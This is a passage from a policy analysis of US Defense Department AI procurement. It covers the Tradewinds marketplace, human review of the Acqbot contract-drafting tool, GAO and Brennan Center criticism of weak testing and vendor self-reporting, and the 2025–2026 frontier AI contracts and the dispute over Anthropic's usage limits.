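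There is a good case for leaving most requirements to the buyer. A public affairs office could use the same tool to summarize press coverage, where a missing caveat would be embarrassing but rarely dangerous. A central panel cannot set one acceptable error rate for both offices. It assesses products for their potential to meet future needs, before anyone has specified a use. Strict central requirements could also deter small companies, which would have to pay for extensive testing before they knew whether any buyer was interested. The Pathway also warns against uniform requirements.

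Many buyers may not know what to ask for. A vendor may negotiate the same contract dozens of times, while a unit may buy only one AI tool in several years. Evangelista said in 2023 that the government often lacked the knowledge to recognize a good deal. CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* asks organizations whether they have "established clear criteria for selecting AI vendors and products", which leaves each organization to decide what those criteria should be. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, a 2022 paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, argued that the Defense Department needed standard definitions of responsible AI's characteristics. Without them, two buyers could both require a "reliable" product but expect it to pass different tests.

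The objection is strongest for information that every buyer needs, such as where the training data came from, what tests the vendor has run and how it announces updates. The CDAO could collect this once and leave error limits and remedies to the buyer. It already does something similar for security. Vendors use the submission form to report their authorizations to operate, and buyers can see the answers, although the panel does not score them. A few more fields would add little work for a vendor that keeps good records, and would give an inexperienced program manager a starting point.

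The choice affects more than one catalogue, because Platform One, an Air Force software organization, launched its own marketplace on the Tradewinds model in September 2024. The published award figures cover money, speed and types of vendor but not contract terms, so it is unclear how well local buyers have filled the gap so far.

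## How she and the department answered concerns about oversight

Evangelista's clearest known statement on oversight is about Acqbot, an AI tool that the CDAO developed under Tradewind to draft contract documents. She described the prototype at a federal technology conference, which MeriTalk's Rascon dated to February 8, 2023. DefenseScoop's *AI bot developed to help Defense Department write contracts faster* quoted her as saying there was "a human reviewing and validating the text at every point". Federal News Network's *DoD builds AI tool to speed up ‘antiquated process’ for contract writing* paraphrased her as saying that the tool made no contracting decisions.

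### What human review of Acqbot covered

The CDAO wanted Acqbot to support a whole purchase. A user would type in a descriptive title, and the tool would expand it into a problem statement, then help draft the "call to industry", which invites vendors to respond. Evangelista hoped vendors could reply in the same workflow and that the AI could then generate the contract. Checking the text at each stage makes sense because a mistake in the problem statement could otherwise carry through to the contract.

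She did not say who would check the text, what they would compare it with or how long they would have. At the same event she asked whether the process could become fast enough to "point, click and buy". Careful review takes time, and drafting tools appeal largely because they save it. People also tend to defer to automated output, a habit called automation bias. In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh and Ayoub (2026) raise this as a danger when commanders review AI-suggested targets. The stakes in contract drafting are lower, but a contracting officer with a deadline and a fluent draft faces a similar temptation to defer to the tool.

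This kind of review is also better at catching errors than omissions. If a draft leaves out the government's right to test a product, the reviewer has no sentence to validate. A drafting tool could help by prompting every AI buyer to consider testing, remedies and data rights, but Evangelista is not known to have proposed this.

Her statement covers only the government's own paperwork, not the AI products that military units buy for operations, which might produce hundreds of results a day without anyone checking each one. Citing her remark as a policy on human control of military AI would be a mistake.

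Acqbot grew a great deal after 2023. By late 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory had secured an authority to operate for it at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive unclassified data, according to Tradewinds' *Year in Review* (2024). In her foreword to that review, Evangelista wrote that the tool now covered every step before an award. Acqbot had more than 70,000 users by June 2026, according to DVIDS's *The Contracting Experience* (2026), which summarizes a military podcast interview with Ryan Connell of the CDAO.

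Connell also discussed using AI to help evaluate vendors' proposals, with a human as "the final decision-maker". This is a weaker assurance than Evangelista's, because a person can make the final decision without having checked every earlier step. The wording comes from a summary of another official's interview, so it doesn't show that the rules for Acqbot changed. Evaluation needs closer review than drafting because an error there can make a company lose the contract. The Defense Health Agency had already moved in this direction by 2024. It told Tradewinds that a product it bought through the marketplace, from a company called Bidscale, supported both source selection and proposal evaluation.

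### Her 2024 podcast and panel appearances

Evangelista hosted *Defense Mavericks*, the official Tradewinds podcast, until June 2024. Its published notes for three relevant episodes contain no statement by her on testing, trust in AI or vendor accountability. The notes have no transcripts, so she may have discussed these subjects in the recordings.

The March 12, 2024 episode with the technology executive Ramsay Brown is titled "Accelerating AI Adoption", but LanguaTalk's episode list, *Defense Mavericks*, gives only its date and length. A month later her guest was Captain Manuel Xavier Lugo, commander of Task Force Lima, the CDAO's group on generative AI. The notes in Defense Mavericks' *Task Force Lima's Mission and Challenges with Captain Manuel Xavier Lugo* (2024) include the headings "Why you should abandon the 'Black Box' mentality" and "Don't be scared of technology, be skeptical".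 Both relate to trust, but the notes do not identify the speaker. Lugo was there to explain the task force's work, so the advice may well have been his.

In June 2024 the podcast carried a panel organized by the media company GovExec. Evangelista appeared with Tyler Sweatt of the software company Second Front and officials from the Air Force Research Laboratory and the research agency DARPA, according to the show notes (Evangelista, *Defense Mavericks*). One segment was about the need to "focus on governance and attention as a currency". The notes again list no speaker for it, and "governance" might refer to how an organization sets its priorities rather than to oversight of AI.

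Her signed foreword from the same year is about speed, access for new vendors and experimentation. Elsewhere in the review, Tradewinds describes an online course called BuyAI, with 750 places and 12 modules on subjects including intellectual property and the responsible use of AI. The course addresses the lack of buyer knowledge that Evangelista had pointed out in 2023. Only the first module was available when Tradewinds published the review.

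### GAO's criticism and the CDAO's doubts about central guidance

GAO complained in 2023 that the department was buying AI without giving its buyers guidance on how to do it. To see what such guidance might contain, GAO gathered information from 13 companies with experience of AI. The factors they considered fell into five groups: understanding the need, making a business case, tailoring the contract, testing proposed products and planning for later work. GAO cautioned that the sample did not represent all companies. But these are ordinary commercial precautions, so the department could not easily dismiss them as an ethical burden that only government faces.

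GAO also reported that officials at the JAIC and the Defense Digital Service, another forerunner of the CDAO, had cautioned against rushing to a first working version of AI that supports warfighting. They said AI needs a lot of data and can behave unexpectedly once in use. Their objection to speed was more specific than the fear of audits and protests that Evangelista described, and their own job was to get technology adopted.

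The department formally agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations, one for the department as a whole and one for each of the three military departments. The services were to write their own guidance after the department issued its version, so a delay by the department could hold up all of them. The Navy expected to update its guidance within 90 days of a new CDAO strategy, and the Air Force was aiming for January 2026, according to GAO. The Army gave no date. The CDAO released the strategy in November 2023 and told GAO that it included guidance on adopting AI, but GAO did not close the recommendation.

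Margaret Palmieri, then the CDAO's deputy chief, was less committed in public. She said of providing department-wide guidance, "I don't know if we necessarily need to" (GovCIO, *DOD CDAO Rethinks Adopting Department-Wide AI Acquisition Guidance*). She told Breaking Defense that the office was trying "not to over centralize" such a large and varied department. The office had some best practices, she said, but was "not necessarily ready for blanket policy guidance quite yet". She also pointed to Tradewind as a way of buying AI that already existed.

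Palmieri's point about uniform rules was reasonable, but guidance can list the questions buyers should ask and leave the answers to them. Tradewind was only a partial substitute for such guidance, because buyers still had to write most of the safeguards themselves. Evangelista is not known to have responded publicly to GAO's review.

### The Brennan Center's case that the rules are too weak

Toh and Ayoub argue that the department often can't tell whether the AI it buys is safe. The AI Ethical Principles are not legally binding and were hard to enforce even when an office tried. The Defense Innovation Unit asked vendors to complete worksheets on topics such as how they would prevent tampering with a model and evaluate its performance. In a 2022 review, the unit found that vendors tended to leave out sensitive information and even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The department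 lacked "appropriate personnel or tools" to assess compliance and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". The unit removed its guidelines from its website in 2025, and Toh and Ayoub could not establish whether it still followed them.

This finding matters for Tradewinds because it comes from another organization that buys commercial technology quickly. A vendor loses little by leaving a worksheet half empty. The government can write a contract that withholds payment until the vendor supplies the information, but it still needs someone who can judge that information.

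Later safeguards had gaps too. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum that required impact assessments, testing and steps against bias for "high-impact" uses of AI. If these requirements would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", an agency's chief AI officer could waive them for a year at a time and renew the waiver indefinitely. The memorandum did not require agencies to report their compliance to Congress. Hegseth then halved the staff of the office that oversees testing of major weapons and ended its contractor support.

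The shift to faster contracts adds to the concern. Spending through other transaction agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO figures that Toh and Ayoub cite. Vendors can often keep more of their intellectual property under these agreements, and a vendor that controls access to its system can make independent testing harder.

To show why the testing matters, Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that the target-recognition tools developed under Project Maven, a military AI program, correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30% of the time in snow. Soldiers were correct 84% of the time. Newer systems may do much better, but a buyer who tested these tools only in good weather would have missed their lower accuracy in snow.

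The Brennan Center's examples show that relying on vendors to report their own problems is risky. Most of the examples concern weapons, targeting and pricing, so they are not evidence that products from the Tradewinds marketplace were unsafe.

The department is not known to have answered the report directly. The CDAO's purchasing agreement for test services, open to all federal agencies, partly addresses the shortage of testers. A program office still has to order the tests, and the testers need access to the product.

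The closest thing to a reply about the principles themselves came from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. In February 2026, a month before the report, he said they were still in place, according to Washington Technology's *The Pentagon says it’s getting its AI providers on ‘the same baseline’*. In a hierarchical department with approved policies, he said, "people follow them. So that's not an issue." But staff who are willing to follow a principle may still be unable to check a vendor's claims. Evangelista was more skeptical of written policy in her AFCEA NOVA talk that month, which GovCIO Media & Research reported, but she was discussing acquisition reform, not AI ethics.

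### Frontier AI contracts after she left the CDAO

Evangelista has no known connection to the department's later decisions on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025 the CDAO awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. When a reporter asked how it had vetted the models, a defense official said the department would assess their risks and opportunities during prototyping. The official declined to answer follow-up questions, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*.

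Testing during a prototype is defensible, since a prototype is meant to show whether something works. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the JAIC, supported experimenting with the models but criticized the official for not mentioning test and evaluation. He said operational use would require both the companies' results and the government's own tests. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization, argued that even experiments were risky. For example, if the military used sensitive data to adapt a model, outsiders might be able to extract that data from its outputs. She also said that proper assessments usually take longer than the department had spent on these awards.

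It is unclear from the official's answer how much vetting took place. Anthropic told DefenseScoop it does "rigorous safety testing" but does not share its model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Shanahan had said that having the weights would let the government do much more than it could with ordinary access.

The contracts also left open what the military could do with the models. Michael later said the department had signed all four "without a lot of specificity". The department answered with the "any lawful use" wording in its January 2026 strategy. According to Lee, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the strategy defined "responsible AI" as systems with no ideological "tuning" and no usage limits beyond those in law. Hegseth described responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely and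 within the laws". Like the reliable principle, this definition covers security, but it omits traceability and the ability to shut a system down.

The strategy did not repeal the five principles, and Michael later said they still applied. But Hegseth announced a "barrier removal" team with the power to waive requirements that are not in statute, which could include the principles. The department wanted access to new models within 30 days of their public release, which left little time for independent tests. Congress, by contrast, had used the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 to call for frameworks on complying with ethical principles when the department develops or buys AI models, as Lee and colleagues point out.

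The demand for "any lawful use" led to a dispute with Anthropic, which wanted to keep its Claude models out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Michael said Anthropic was the only holdout among the four companies. At an industry event, he told Washington Technology's reporter and others that it would be "extremely dangerous" if a company's built-in safeguards stopped an AI agent from working during military use. Commanders need to know what a tool will refuse to do, and there is a good argument that elected governments, rather than their suppliers, should set military policy. But a limit of "lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does, and Toh and Ayoub argue that federal law barely addresses the risks of AI in warfare.

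By March 6, 2026, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, although the military was reportedly still using Claude in systems that helped identify targets in Iran. OpenAI had negotiated its own agreement, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). Jon Bateman noted on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that the fight over who controls military AI had also reached the courts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, called the wider pattern "regulation by contract" and warned that it may be a poor way to govern surveillance, autonomous weapons and intelligence oversight.

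The dispute shows how much such safeguards depend on bargaining power. Anthropic could refuse a term, but the department had three other suppliers and could penalize the company. Under the clauses promised in the RAI Pathway, the government would have used its power to demand tests, records and remedies from vendors. That works only if the department insists on those terms, because the people an AI system affects take no part in the negotiation.
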